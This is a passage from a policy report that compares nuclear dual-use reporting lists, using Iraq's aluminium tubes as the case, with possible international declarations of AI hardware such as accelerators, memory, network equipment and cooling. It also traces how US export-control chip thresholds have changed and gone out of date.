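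Someone had also asked a supplier about tubes 84 millimetres wide, which would not have fitted the rocket. The Survey Group found no clear sign that the inquiry came from Iraq. It pointed out that Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminium shafts 120 millimetres wide. A wider tube makes a better centrifuge, but Iraq was using the shafts in its rocket work.

By 2004 the Senate committee had concluded that even the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for "an Iraqi conventional rocket program and not a nuclear program", as the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* quotes it. The Robb–Silberman commission found that analysts had gone wrong by concentrating on whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges, which every agency agreed they could, and setting aside the evidence that they were better suited to rockets. Committee 24 had faced the same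 distinction, between items "capable of" a use and items "for" that use, when it drafted Annex I.

### The same tubes under three lists

Three sets of rules could have applied to the tubes: the reporting duty in Annex II, the suppliers' dual-use list, and the restrictions that the Security Council imposed on Iraq after the Gulf War. *Declaration of Certain Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials and Related Technology Items* (2002), from South Africa's Department of Trade and Industry, reproduces the dual-use list of March 2000, which was current when Iraq ordered the tubes. Entry 2.C.1 of that list covers aluminium alloys. The column for the Security Council's list follows the Senate committee's description.

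| Feature of the tubes | Annex II, 5.1.1(b) | Dual-use list, 2.C.1 | Security Council list for Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength: well over 460 megapascals | 460 or more: met | 460 or more: met | High-strength alloy: met |
| Diameter: 81 mm outside, 74.4 mm inside | 75 to 400 mm: met if measured outside | Over 75 mm outside: met | Over 75 mm: met |
| Wall: 3.3 mm | 12 mm or less: met | No limit | No limit mentioned |
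| Purpose: rockets | Centrifuges only: not met | No purpose test in the entry | Barred whatever the purpose |
| Consequence | No report due | Export licence needed | Import forbidden |

The Annex II column is hypothetical, because China's Additional Protocol took effect only in March 2002. Its result also depends on whether the diameter is measured inside or outside the tube, and the entry gives only "a diameter". Measured inside, the Iraqi tubes are 0.6 millimetres too narrow. Annex II does specify an internal diameter for molecular pumps, another part of a centrifuge. An exporting government could have used the ambiguity in the tube entry to avoid reporting the tubes, without having to address their purpose.

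If the government measured the tubes from the outside, they met every numerical criterion, and whether to report them depended entirely on their purpose. The Survey Group's findings suggest that the correct answer was to report nothing. In 2001, however, the exporter's officials would have had to reach that answer by themselves. The American agencies disagreed about the question even though they had a sample to test.

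The dual-use entry avoids this difficulty by not specifying a purpose. It covers any tube that is strong and wide enough, whether the buyer makes rotors, rockets or aircraft. Under a technical note, the strength requirement covers alloys both before and after heat treatment, so a seller cannot get around the entry by shipping soft tubes for the buyer to harden.

Purpose matters later, when an official decides whether to grant the licence. Under the guidelines in the IAEA's *Communications of 30 November 1995 Received from Certain Member States* (1996), the exporting government should get a statement of the intended use from the buyer. It should consider whether the item suits that use, whether the use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a record of secret procurement. The official can refuse the licence if the risk of diversion seems unacceptable, without proving that the tubes are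 for centrifuges.

The Security Council went further for Iraq and banned the import outright. In April 2001 the Energy Department's analysts judged that the tubes were unlikely to be for a centrifuge, but wrote in the same paper that delivering them would violate the ban "regardless of end use". Iraq therefore had to hide the purchase even if it wanted the tubes only for rockets, which weakens the CIA's argument from secrecy. CIA analysts who followed Iraq's trade told the Senate committee's staff that Iraq also used front companies to buy everyday goods it could have bought legally.

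### Errors in each kind of test

A numerical test gives the same result to everyone who measures properly, but it covers many goods bought for legitimate uses and can miss some bought for illicit ones. A tube with an outside diameter of 74 millimetres is outside entry 2.C.1 even if the buyer is building centrifuges. A purpose test can in principle distinguish tubes for rockets from tubes for centrifuge rotors, but it is least reliable when the buyer lies. If Iraq had been building centrifuges and had told its supplier that the tubes were for rockets, an exporting government that believed this would have reported nothing under Annex II.

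The harm a mistake does depends on what the list is for. If a government unnecessarily reports a shipment of rocket tubes to the IAEA, officials and an analyst lose a little time, but if it unnecessarily refuses a licence, a manufacturer loses a sale. Broad numerical definitions are therefore less of a problem in reporting rules than in export controls, provided that the extra reports do not overwhelm the people who read them. Annex II only requires reports, but it has the narrower test of the two lists here because it began as an export-control list.

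The tubes also show how an earlier declaration can help establish what an item is for. Iraq had declared the alloy, dimensions and use of its rocket tubes in 1996, under the special inspections that followed the Gulf War. When the new order appeared in 2001, the Energy Department took about a month to connect it to that declaration. Annex II would not have produced such a record, because its entry does not cover rocket tubes and nobody has to report them.

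## Which AI components a declaration could list

Governments have no list for AI hardware like the one analysts could consult when they argued over Iraq's tubes, so they would first have to decide which items to name. The obvious candidates are accelerators, their memory, servers, network switches, optical transceivers and liquid-cooling equipment. Richard Hooper's test for Annex I, whether a process can run without an item and whether the item proves that the process exists, also works for these parts. The process here is large-scale AI, meaning thousands of accelerators working on one task.

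### Accelerators

Accelerators pass the first half of the test, because ordinary processors can do the same arithmetic but far too slowly to train a leading model. It is less clear whether they pass the second half, because scientists also use accelerators for simulations, and a data center may rent out thousands of them to customers who each need only a few. Still, a building with several thousand data-center accelerators is probably doing AI work of some kind.

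The best substitutes are powerful gaming GPUs. In a 2024 MIRI paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart warn that future methods might let people pool gaming GPUs for training. They expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice a very large pool.

Few companies make accelerators. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Most come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run. China has a smaller supply chain of its own.

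It is much harder to find out where the chips go. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has identified house only about 15 percent of the total. Its search covered only large sites, so a wider search would find more. Even so, a declaration that listed the location of each group of chips would give other governments a great deal of information they can't get from public sources.

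### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is the stacked, fast memory that feeds an accelerator's processor. Only three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Each Rubin GPU in Nvidia's current flagship, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 288, so a cluster of 65,536 Rubin GPUs would contain about 19 million gigabytes.

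Some supercomputer processors and network equipment also use HBM, but accelerators are its main market. HBM is not strictly necessary for AI. Nvidia sells racks of Groq chips, which rely on memory built into the processor, to work alongside the Vera Rubin when customers run finished models. A list that defined accelerators only by their HBM would miss these chips.

Declaring memory separately adds little once a factory has sealed it into an accelerator, since anyone who knows the chip's model knows how much memory it has. Declarations would be more useful earlier, when the memory is shipped to the packaging plant. Suppose a plant receives 2.88 million gigabytes, enough for 10,000 Rubin GPUs, and its government reports 8,000 finished accelerators. The rest of the memory must have been stored, scrapped or built into accelerators that the government hasn't declared. The United States wanted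 the IAEA to compare the capacity and output of rotor-tube plants in the same way.

### Servers

A cluster of 65,536 accelerators requires 8,192 servers with eight chips each, or 911 racks with 72 GPUs each. Taiwanese companies assemble many of these machines, as does Supermicro in California.

Servers are easier to count than chips, because an inspector can see them without opening anything. But a server is evidence of AI only if it contains accelerators, and ordinary businesses own millions that do not. An entry for servers would therefore have to refer to the entry for accelerators for its definition, much as Annex I refers to Annex II. A government that had the chips could also avoid buying listed servers by having its own built, because the chassis, power supplies and circuit boards are replaceable.

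### Switches and optical transceivers

Accelerators in different servers exchange results through switches, which are boxes with dozens of ports that forward data between machines. Most of the longer links are optical fibres. At each end of a fibre, a plug-in module called an optical transceiver converts electrical signals into light and back.

The numbers follow from the shape of the network. Suppose an operator wants a non-blocking network, in which every accelerator can send data at full speed at the same time, and builds it in three tiers from switches with *k* ports each:

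- In the bottom tier, each switch uses half its ports for accelerators and half for links upward. With *k*²/2 switches, this tier connects *k*²/2 × *k*/2 = *k*³/4 accelerators.
- The middle tier also has *k*²/2 switches, again with half their ports facing down and half facing up.
- The top tier has only downward links, so *k*²/4 switches are enough.

The total is 5*k*²/4 switches. With 64-port switches, the network connects 65,536 accelerators and needs 5,120 switches, or about one for every 13 accelerators. Its capacity is the same at every level, so each of its three levels has as many links as there are accelerators. That makes three links, with six ends, per accelerator. If every link is optical and every end has its own transceiver, the cluster needs 393,216 transceivers.

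Real designs differ from this one. The network-equipment maker Cisco has a reference design, updated in August 2026, for up to 73,728 GPUs of the generation before Rubin, in 1,024 racks of 72. It uses 7,552 switches with 64 sockets each, whereas the formula gives 5,760 for that many GPUs. Cisco groups the racks in pairs and gives each pair its own eight bottom-tier switches, so that GPUs in the same pair are only one switch apart. This leaves 28 of the 64 sockets empty on each bottom-tier switch.

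Cisco's design also needs six transceivers per GPU, 442,368 in total, but for a different reason. It splits each GPU's connection into two half-speed links to separate networks, so that one failure can't cut the GPU off. That doubles the link ends to twelve per GPU, but each transceiver serves two of them.

For smaller clusters, two tiers are enough. Nvidia's *Major Components*, a parts list for 4,608 Rubin GPUs, has only 100 switches in the network that joins the GPUs, mainly because each switch has more than twice as many full-speed ports as Cisco's. Two tiers mean four link ends per GPU, and the transceivers on the switches serve two links each, which brings the number down to about 2.5. (One line of the list gives 2,034 transceivers, apparently a slip for 2,304, the number that the cable count implies.)

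| Network | GPUs | Switches | Transceivers | Transceivers per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, by formula | 65,536 | 5,120 | up to 393,216 | up to 6 |
| Three tiers, Cisco | 73,728 | 7,552 | 442,368 | 6 |
| Two tiers, Cisco | 4,608 | 328 | 18,432 | 4 |
| Two tiers, Nvidia | 4,608 | 100 | about 11,520 | about 2.5 |

Copper cables need no optical transceivers, but at these speeds they work only over a few metres. If the links between the accelerators and the bottom tier were copper, the six in the formula would fall to four. Racks with 72 GPUs also have an internal network, separate from the one in the table, that runs over copper and adds no optical transceivers.

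Many companies could supply the switches and transceivers. Cisco offers switches with either its own chips or Nvidia's, and Broadcom is another large maker of switch chips. Transceiver makers include Innolight and Eoptolink in China and Coherent in the United States. Large-scale training needs a fast network, but the network can take many forms, some of which use fewer switches. Google's accelerators, for example, communicate mainly over direct links from chip to chip, according to a Google paper that Scher and Thiergart quote.

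### Checking declared chips against network parts

If a government declared both its accelerators and its network equipment, inspectors could compare the two. Suppose it declares 73,728 GPUs at one site, and trade records show that 442,368 transceivers went there. These figures match Cisco's design, which uses six transceivers per GPU. But a three-tier network with undivided links and two-link transceivers on every switch needs only 3.5 per GPU, so the same shipment could serve about 126,000 GPUs. Inspectors might therefore detect that a government had hidden half its chips, but probably not a tenth of them.

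Purchases also exceed what is installed at any one time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough that operators periodically replace them. Inspectors would need records of spares and discarded parts before they could treat a surplus as suspicious.

The bigger problem is that ordinary data centers use many of the same products. Even inside an AI cluster, some switches handle storage and management instead of linking accelerators. For a cluster of 36,864 GPUs, Cisco lists 4,160 switches for the accelerator links and another 434 for storage and management, and the customer may buy the same model for both purposes. Cloud companies can also use such switches to connect machines that run websites and databases. If every buyer had to declare them, most of the reports might be unrelated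 to AI.

A narrower entry would produce fewer false alarms but miss more clusters. Nvidia's *Network Fabrics* describes a design that joins GPUs with InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, and uses the more widespread Ethernet for storage and management. An entry limited to InfiniBand switches would leave out most office and cloud networks, but also Cisco's design, which uses Ethernet throughout.

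The switch chips inside a 72-GPU rack would make a better check. The racks that Cisco uses have 18 of them, one for every four GPUs, and the chips have little use apart from connecting GPUs. A customer who bought 1,800 such chips for a site with 3,600 declared GPUs would have twice as many as the racks could hold. But this ratio applies to only one company's product. Eight-GPU servers need a different number of switch chips, and other accelerators use other connections.

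### Liquid cooling

A cold plate is a metal block that sits on top of a chip. Coolant flowing through channels inside the block carries the heat away. A coolant distribution unit pumps the coolant around the racks and passes the heat to the building's water system. Asia Vital Components and Cooler Master make cold plates, Vertiv makes distribution units, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* include all the cooling equipment from cold plates to cooling towers.

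A liquid-cooled rack needs dozens of cold plates and either its own coolant distribution unit or a share of a larger one. Tom's Hardware reported that the cooling system for a rack of the previous generation costs about $50,000, and estimated $56,000 for the generation after it. The chips cost far more, since 72 accelerators would come to over $2 million even at the H100's 2025 price.

Current AI racks give off an unusual amount of heat. Nvidia lists a maximum of 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack, so the 911 racks in the earlier example could draw up to about 207 megawatts. Bizo and Davis, of the data-center advisory body Uptime Institute, report that 69 percent of the operators in a 2026 survey had less than 10 kilowatts per rack, and only 3 percent had 50 or more. For their densest rack, 13 percent reported 50 kilowatts or more.

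A declaration rule for racks above 100 kilowatts would therefore catch few ordinary data centers today. A rule about cooling equipment is harder to write, because one large distribution unit can cool either a single AI rack or a whole row of ordinary ones, and its capacity alone doesn't show which. Racks are also getting denser for reasons other than AI. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) finds that enterprise workloads, the everyday computing of businesses, remain a key reason. The Uptime Institute (2026) notes that the industry was advocating direct liquid cooling well before the AI boom of late 2022.

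Cooling rules would also be easy to get around. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts eight servers, with eight Rubin GPUs each, in a rack that draws about 225 kilowatts, and tells customers that they may need to use fewer servers per rack if their building can't support that. A rack with one server would draw about 28 kilowatts. In the 2026 survey, 26 percent of operators said their densest rack drew between 20 and 49 kilowatts, so a one-server rack would not stand out. Some older accelerators, including some H100s, use air cooling instead of liquid. Scher and Thiergart accept that AI cooling equipment may look distinctive but think a government could hide the difference fairly easily.

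The newest racks may also make cooling harder to spot. Nvidia specifies that coolant can enter its Vera Rubin racks at 45 °C. Outdoor air can cool water to that temperature in most climates, so the site may not need the large refrigeration machines that analysts look for in satellite images.

### Electricity as a check

Power supplies and transformers are too common to list, but a site's total power is useful to compare with the number of chips it declares. However, figures for how many chips a given amount of power can run vary widely. Nvidia says that 100 megawatts can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs if its software manages the power closely. Supermicro plans for 1,152 GPUs per 5 megawatts, or about 23,000 per 100 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need 6 megawatts, which is equivalent to more than 80,000 per 100 megawatts.

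Inspectors can infer little about the number of chips from a 100-megawatt supply unless they also know the chip model and how the operator manages its power. Power data can still help them spot large discrepancies. If a company declares 10,000 Rubin GPUs and nothing else, those GPUs should need between 25 and 45 megawatts. If the site steadily uses 100, inspectors have a good reason to ask what else is running there.

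Power is a poor guide to small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart worry about these smaller sites because a government could spread a training run over twenty locations with 5,000 chips each. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts, so a government could also hide a cluster in an existing building.

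### What the published proposals would track

Most proposals concentrate on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including MIRI's draft treaty and the Oxford study by Harack and colleagues. Seven would keep a registry of where chips are, and six would track chip production. The comparison has no category for tracking switches, transceivers or cooling equipment. Five proposals would restrict the speed or delay of links between chips, which regulates the network without requiring anyone to declare its parts.

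Other papers discuss inspecting network equipment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests checking cables and the layout of connections to enforce a limit on cluster size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices that inspectors could attach to network cards, switches or the links between chips to sample the data passing through them. Inspectors would need a diagram of the network for this, but not a national count of switches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry of individually numbered chips to states' accounts of nuclear material, and applies the idea only to chips.

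MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, defines "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. But the register that each government would update every 90 days covers only the chips in its larger clusters and their "associated interconnects", a term the draft does not define. Monitoring of production would start with the factories that make HBM and processors and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. The draft leaves other "relevant hardware" to an annex that nobody has written. Scher and Thiergart add that MIRI prefers tracking chips to tracking data centers partly because chips are closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate. The 2025 version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds export controls on "major components" but doesn't specify which ones.

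The longest list comes from *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, in which Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools. One of these is the physical inventory listing, a complete account of the nuclear material at a facility. Krawec's counterpart is a confidential "hardware inventory report" on all the chips, host processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems in use at a data center.

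| Component | Krawec's inventory report | MIRI draft: register of clusters | MIRI draft: production monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes | Not separately | Yes |
| Servers | Yes, as boards and nodes | Not separately | Yes, at assembly |
| Switches | Yes, as networking hardware | Possibly, as interconnects | Not named |
| Optical transceivers | Not named | Not named | Not named |
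| Liquid-cooling equipment | Yes, as cooling systems | No | Not named |

None of these proposals names optical transceivers, though "networking hardware" could include them. None defines a cold plate or a coolant distribution unit, or sets a size above which one would have to be declared. Krawec's list is the most complete, but it suits an inspection of a known AI site better than a national declaration. Most of its items are in every data center, so a government that had to report them all would submit a very long document with only a few lines on accelerators.

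Krawec rates the inventory report's feasibility as low because it would need an international body with the power to demand it. This institutional obstacle would apply equally to a report that listed only accelerators.

Krawec gives the IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme a medium rating. The original scheme deals largely with trade, but in Krawec's AI version, developers would publish information about their computing use, safety tests and outside audits. Trade appears only in the proposal that Krawec rates highest, a public database modelled on the IAEA's collection of open sources, which could include shipping information on computing hardware. Independent researchers could build this database without any government's consent.

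The IAEA's analysts can compare trade data with governments' own reports. No government yet declares its exports of AI accelerators to an international body, so researchers could check shipping records only against other public sources.

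## How quickly numerical definitions of AI chips go out of date

A list that covers accelerators has to define which chips count, most obviously by setting a minimum speed. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has done this in its export controls since October 2022, which is the longest record of a numerical definition of AI hardware. BIS has since issued at least six more rules on the subject. Because these rules require licences, they have given chip makers a stronger reason to stay below the limits than a declaration requirement would.

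### How the rules measure a chip

BIS now uses two measures, both defined in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Most AI arithmetic consists of these steps. Data sheets count each step as two operations, which is why there is a 2. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied.

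A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest result. The speed is the theoretical peak given in the maker's manual or brochure. It excludes "sparse" speeds, which makers get by letting the chip skip multiplications by zero.

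The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic). Only dies with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards this area.

| Nvidia chip | Year | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
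| H100 | 2022 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2024 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 at 8 bits | 140,000 | not published | about 80 |

The speeds are Nvidia's own figures. Rubin's density is an estimate that assumes two dies, each close to the largest size that lithography machines can print. Nvidia also advertises a higher speed for running trained models on Rubin, which would give a TPP of 200,000 if the rule counts that speed.

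From the A100 to Rubin, TPP grew 28-fold in about six years, doubling roughly every 1.25 years. Some of that growth came from putting two dies in one package. Density grew about 13-fold, doubling every 1.6 years.

### The first limit and the chips built around it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The A100 only just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The bureau wanted to keep such chips out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

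The following month Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was an H100 with the same change. Neither needed a licence, although the H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold.

BIS took a year to respond. It had learned, according to the 2023 rule, that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. In a statement announcing the change, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the condition about links. (The rule itself is confused on this point. In a reply to one commenter BIS wrote that it was keeping the condition, but the new list entry doesn't contain it.)

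Dropping the condition about links was enough to capture the A800 and H800, since both have a TPP above 4,800, although Export Compliance Daily reported officials as saying that the new density threshold would capture them. BIS added the density threshold to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. For example, two half-size A100s, each with a TPP of 2,496 on 413 square millimetres of silicon, would do the work of one A100, and neither would need a licence under a limit on TPP alone. But each would have the same density as a full A100, 6.0, which is above the 2023 rule's limit of 5.92.

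The rule has an upper and a lower tier:

- **Upper tier:** TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more
- **Lower tier:** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

For lower-tier chips, exporters could notify BIS and wait 25 days instead of applying for a licence.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, avoided both tiers. It has the same large die as the H100 with most of the arithmetic disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 below one lower-tier limit, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 that would otherwise apply. Its memory is faster than the H100's, which helps when running finished models, but neither TPP nor density measures memory. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had notified it that the H20 would need a licence. The government did not change the published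 thresholds, and it agreed that summer to allow sales again.

BIS also had to correct the measure itself. It received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, including one that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry. The original text took the bit length from the longest input or output. Chips often multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so someone reading the rule literally could have calculated a score four times what BIS intended. The 2023 formula takes the bit length only from the numbers being multiplied. Nobody has corrected the similar ambiguity about diameter in Annex II's rotor-tube entry.

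### Memory, factories and remote access

In December 2024 BIS extended the list from finished accelerators to high-bandwidth memory. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) puts the limit at 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, so a 100-square-millimetre stack is on the list if it delivers more than 200 gigabytes a second. BIS said it added this memory because it is "an important part of the production process" for advanced chips. Until then, a Chinese company that designed its own accelerator could buy the memory abroad without a US licence.

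The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published two more rules in January 2025, a day apart. The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January would have required licences for accelerators worldwide and, according to a BIS page, gave countries allocations measured in TPP. Industry and allied governments protested. In May the new administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

The other, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), was for companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Such a manufacturer may not know a chip's TPP, but it can estimate how many transistors it has printed. The rule therefore presumes that an advanced chip belongs in the upper tier unless someone shows otherwise. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the manufacturer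 can do so, for example, by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, an increase of only a third in four years. None of the other thresholds that define chips has a scheduled increase.

The next change began on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to China, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832, more than three times the upper-tier limit and nearly seven times the H20's.

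The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out on 15 January without raising the limit. The H200 stayed on the list and still needed a licence, but officials would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule also cites AMD's MI325X as an example of an eligible chip, and by AMD's specifications its TPP is about 20,900. The government appears to have chosen the TPP threshold to include these chips, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to stay within the government's limits.

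The January 2026 rule also no longer relies only on makers' specifications. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. An AI declaration could use the same check, because otherwise a government that reports a chip's TPP is only repeating the maker's figure.

The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It responds to Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers over the internet, and requires a licence for exports to data centers that supply such companies with a large amount of computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s but only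 86 Rubins. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions no change to the chip thresholds, so the 4,800 limit from 2022 apparently still stands.

### When ordinary products reach a threshold

If a threshold stays fixed while products improve, it gradually takes in goods that nobody meant to cover. How soon depends on how far below the threshold a product starts. Suppose the performance of some kind of product doubles every *d* years, and today's version has 1/*r* of the threshold performance. After *t* years its performance has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). It reaches the threshold when that factor equals *r*, so:

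*t* = *d* × log₂(*r*)

Nvidia's gaming cards can be used to test this. The RTX 3090, released in September 2020, has a TPP of about 2,270, so *r* for the 4,800 threshold is 2.1. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the doubling time for AI chips in general at about two years. With *d* = 2, a gaming card should have reached the threshold after 2.2 years. The RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,280, went on sale 2.1 years after the RTX 3090, the same month BIS introduced the threshold.

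TPP then grew much more slowly. The RTX 5090 of January 2025 has a TPP of about 6,700, and at that pace a doubling would take nearly seven years. The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of *d*, which differs between kinds of product and changes over time.

| Product's TPP today | Share of the 4,800 threshold | Doubling every 1.25 years | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
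| 2,400 | 1/2 | 1.3 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| 1,200 | 1/4 | 2.5 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 320 | 1/15 | 4.9 years | 7.8 years | 15.6 years |

The last row is for a laptop whose AI processor performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the minimum Microsoft set in 2024 for its Copilot+ computers. If laptops improved as fast as chips in general, they would pass the 4,800 threshold in the early 2030s, and a government that declared every chip above it would be reporting millions of laptops.

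BIS anticipated that its density limits would catch more and more consumer products as they improved, so its 2023 rule exempts chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centers. Consumer chips above 4,800, such as the RTX 4090, stayed on the list, although exporters could notify BIS instead of applying for a licence. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

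The exemption depends on what the maker intended, so it brings back the kind of purpose test that caused trouble with Iraq's tubes. The test is probably easier to apply to chips, because a company that sells them to data centers has to advertise them.

### Changes that leave a list too narrow

A fixed list can also quickly fail to cover hardware that matters. Nvidia needed about a month to offer the A800, because slowing the links on an existing chip requires no new design, while BIS needed a year to revise its rule. A company that only had to declare its chips would have less reason to modify them to avoid the list, since a report costs far less than a lost sale. But it would again have a reason if a treaty also limited how many listed chips anyone could hold, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

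A list can also go out of date when new kinds of component replace the ones it names, which is likely to happen with optical transceivers on any list that includes network equipment. In 2025 Nvidia announced switches with the optics built into the same package as the switch chip, so they need no plug-in transceivers. In the three-tier network of 65,536 accelerators described earlier, each accelerator accounts for six link ends, five of them on switches. If every switch had built-in optics, the cluster would need only 65,536 plug-in transceivers instead of 393,216. Inspectors who still expected six per accelerator would conclude that the site had about 11,000 accelerators.

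Drafters could cover both designs by defining the item by its function, converting electrical signals to light above a certain speed, but the speed threshold would still go out of date. Transceivers for AI clusters have gone from 400 to 1,600 gigabits a second within a few years, and ordinary data centers tend to buy the older speeds as prices fall. Servers have also changed, so an entry written in 2022 for machines with eight accelerators would be a poor fit for racks in which 72 work as a single machine.

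Better algorithms weaken a hardware threshold even if chips don't improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At eight months, the requirement falls about 23-fold in three years. If chips also double in speed every two years, the number of chips needed halves every six months, so a task that took 1,600 chips would take only 100 after two years.

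Companies that build the leading models have used these gains to build larger models, so their clusters would stay well above any threshold set today. The greater risk is that someone else repeats an old result with equipment too small to have to be declared.

Number formats have a similar effect. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 can do 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or, if it supports the format, 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. As developers learn to train models with shorter numbers, they get more useful work from each unit of TPP.

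Faster consumer products are a reason to raise the threshold, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. A threshold that rose automatically with chip speeds would keep the number of reports manageable, but it would allow increasingly capable systems to go undeclared. Drafters therefore have to decide whether to cover the most powerful hardware of the day or any hardware that can produce a particular result. The second option would probably require them to accept reports on consumer chips or count hardware in large groups.

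### Technical ageing and political reversal

Only some of the American revisions happened because the numbers had aged:

| Rule | What changed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First thresholds for AI chips | New policy towards China |
| October 2023 | Links dropped, density added | Chips built to avoid the limits |
| December 2024 | Memory added | A component the list had missed |
| 15 January 2025 | Worldwide licences, country allocations | New policy, abandoned that May |
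| 16 January 2025 | Transistor counts for manufacturers | Requests for clearer checks on customers |
| January 2026 | Easier licensing for H200-class chips | Presidential decision |
| November 2026 | Remote access, five more countries | Use of chips abroad, diversion |

Of the six rules after the first, those of October 2023 and December 2024 are the clearest cases of a definition no longer covering the right hardware. The others mostly changed who needed a licence, how willing the government was to grant one, or how to check. No new technology appeared between the old policy and the January 2026 rule, although Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said of that rule that "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology". The president had announced the decision five weeks before the rule.

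Political changes can make a rule hard to follow even when its numbers are sound. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS announced it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster describe uncertainty over which parts still applied. In May 2026 BIS had to confirm that sales to Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a gap in the rules, and that officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed.

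In its January 2026 rule, BIS changed only the licensing policy for the H200 and left the chip on the list, so exporters could go on classifying it as before. A treaty could likewise keep its definitions separate from any limits on what states may own or sell. Governments could then relax or tighten the limits without changing what they declare, and reports from different years would remain comparable.

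### How much faster this is than the nuclear case

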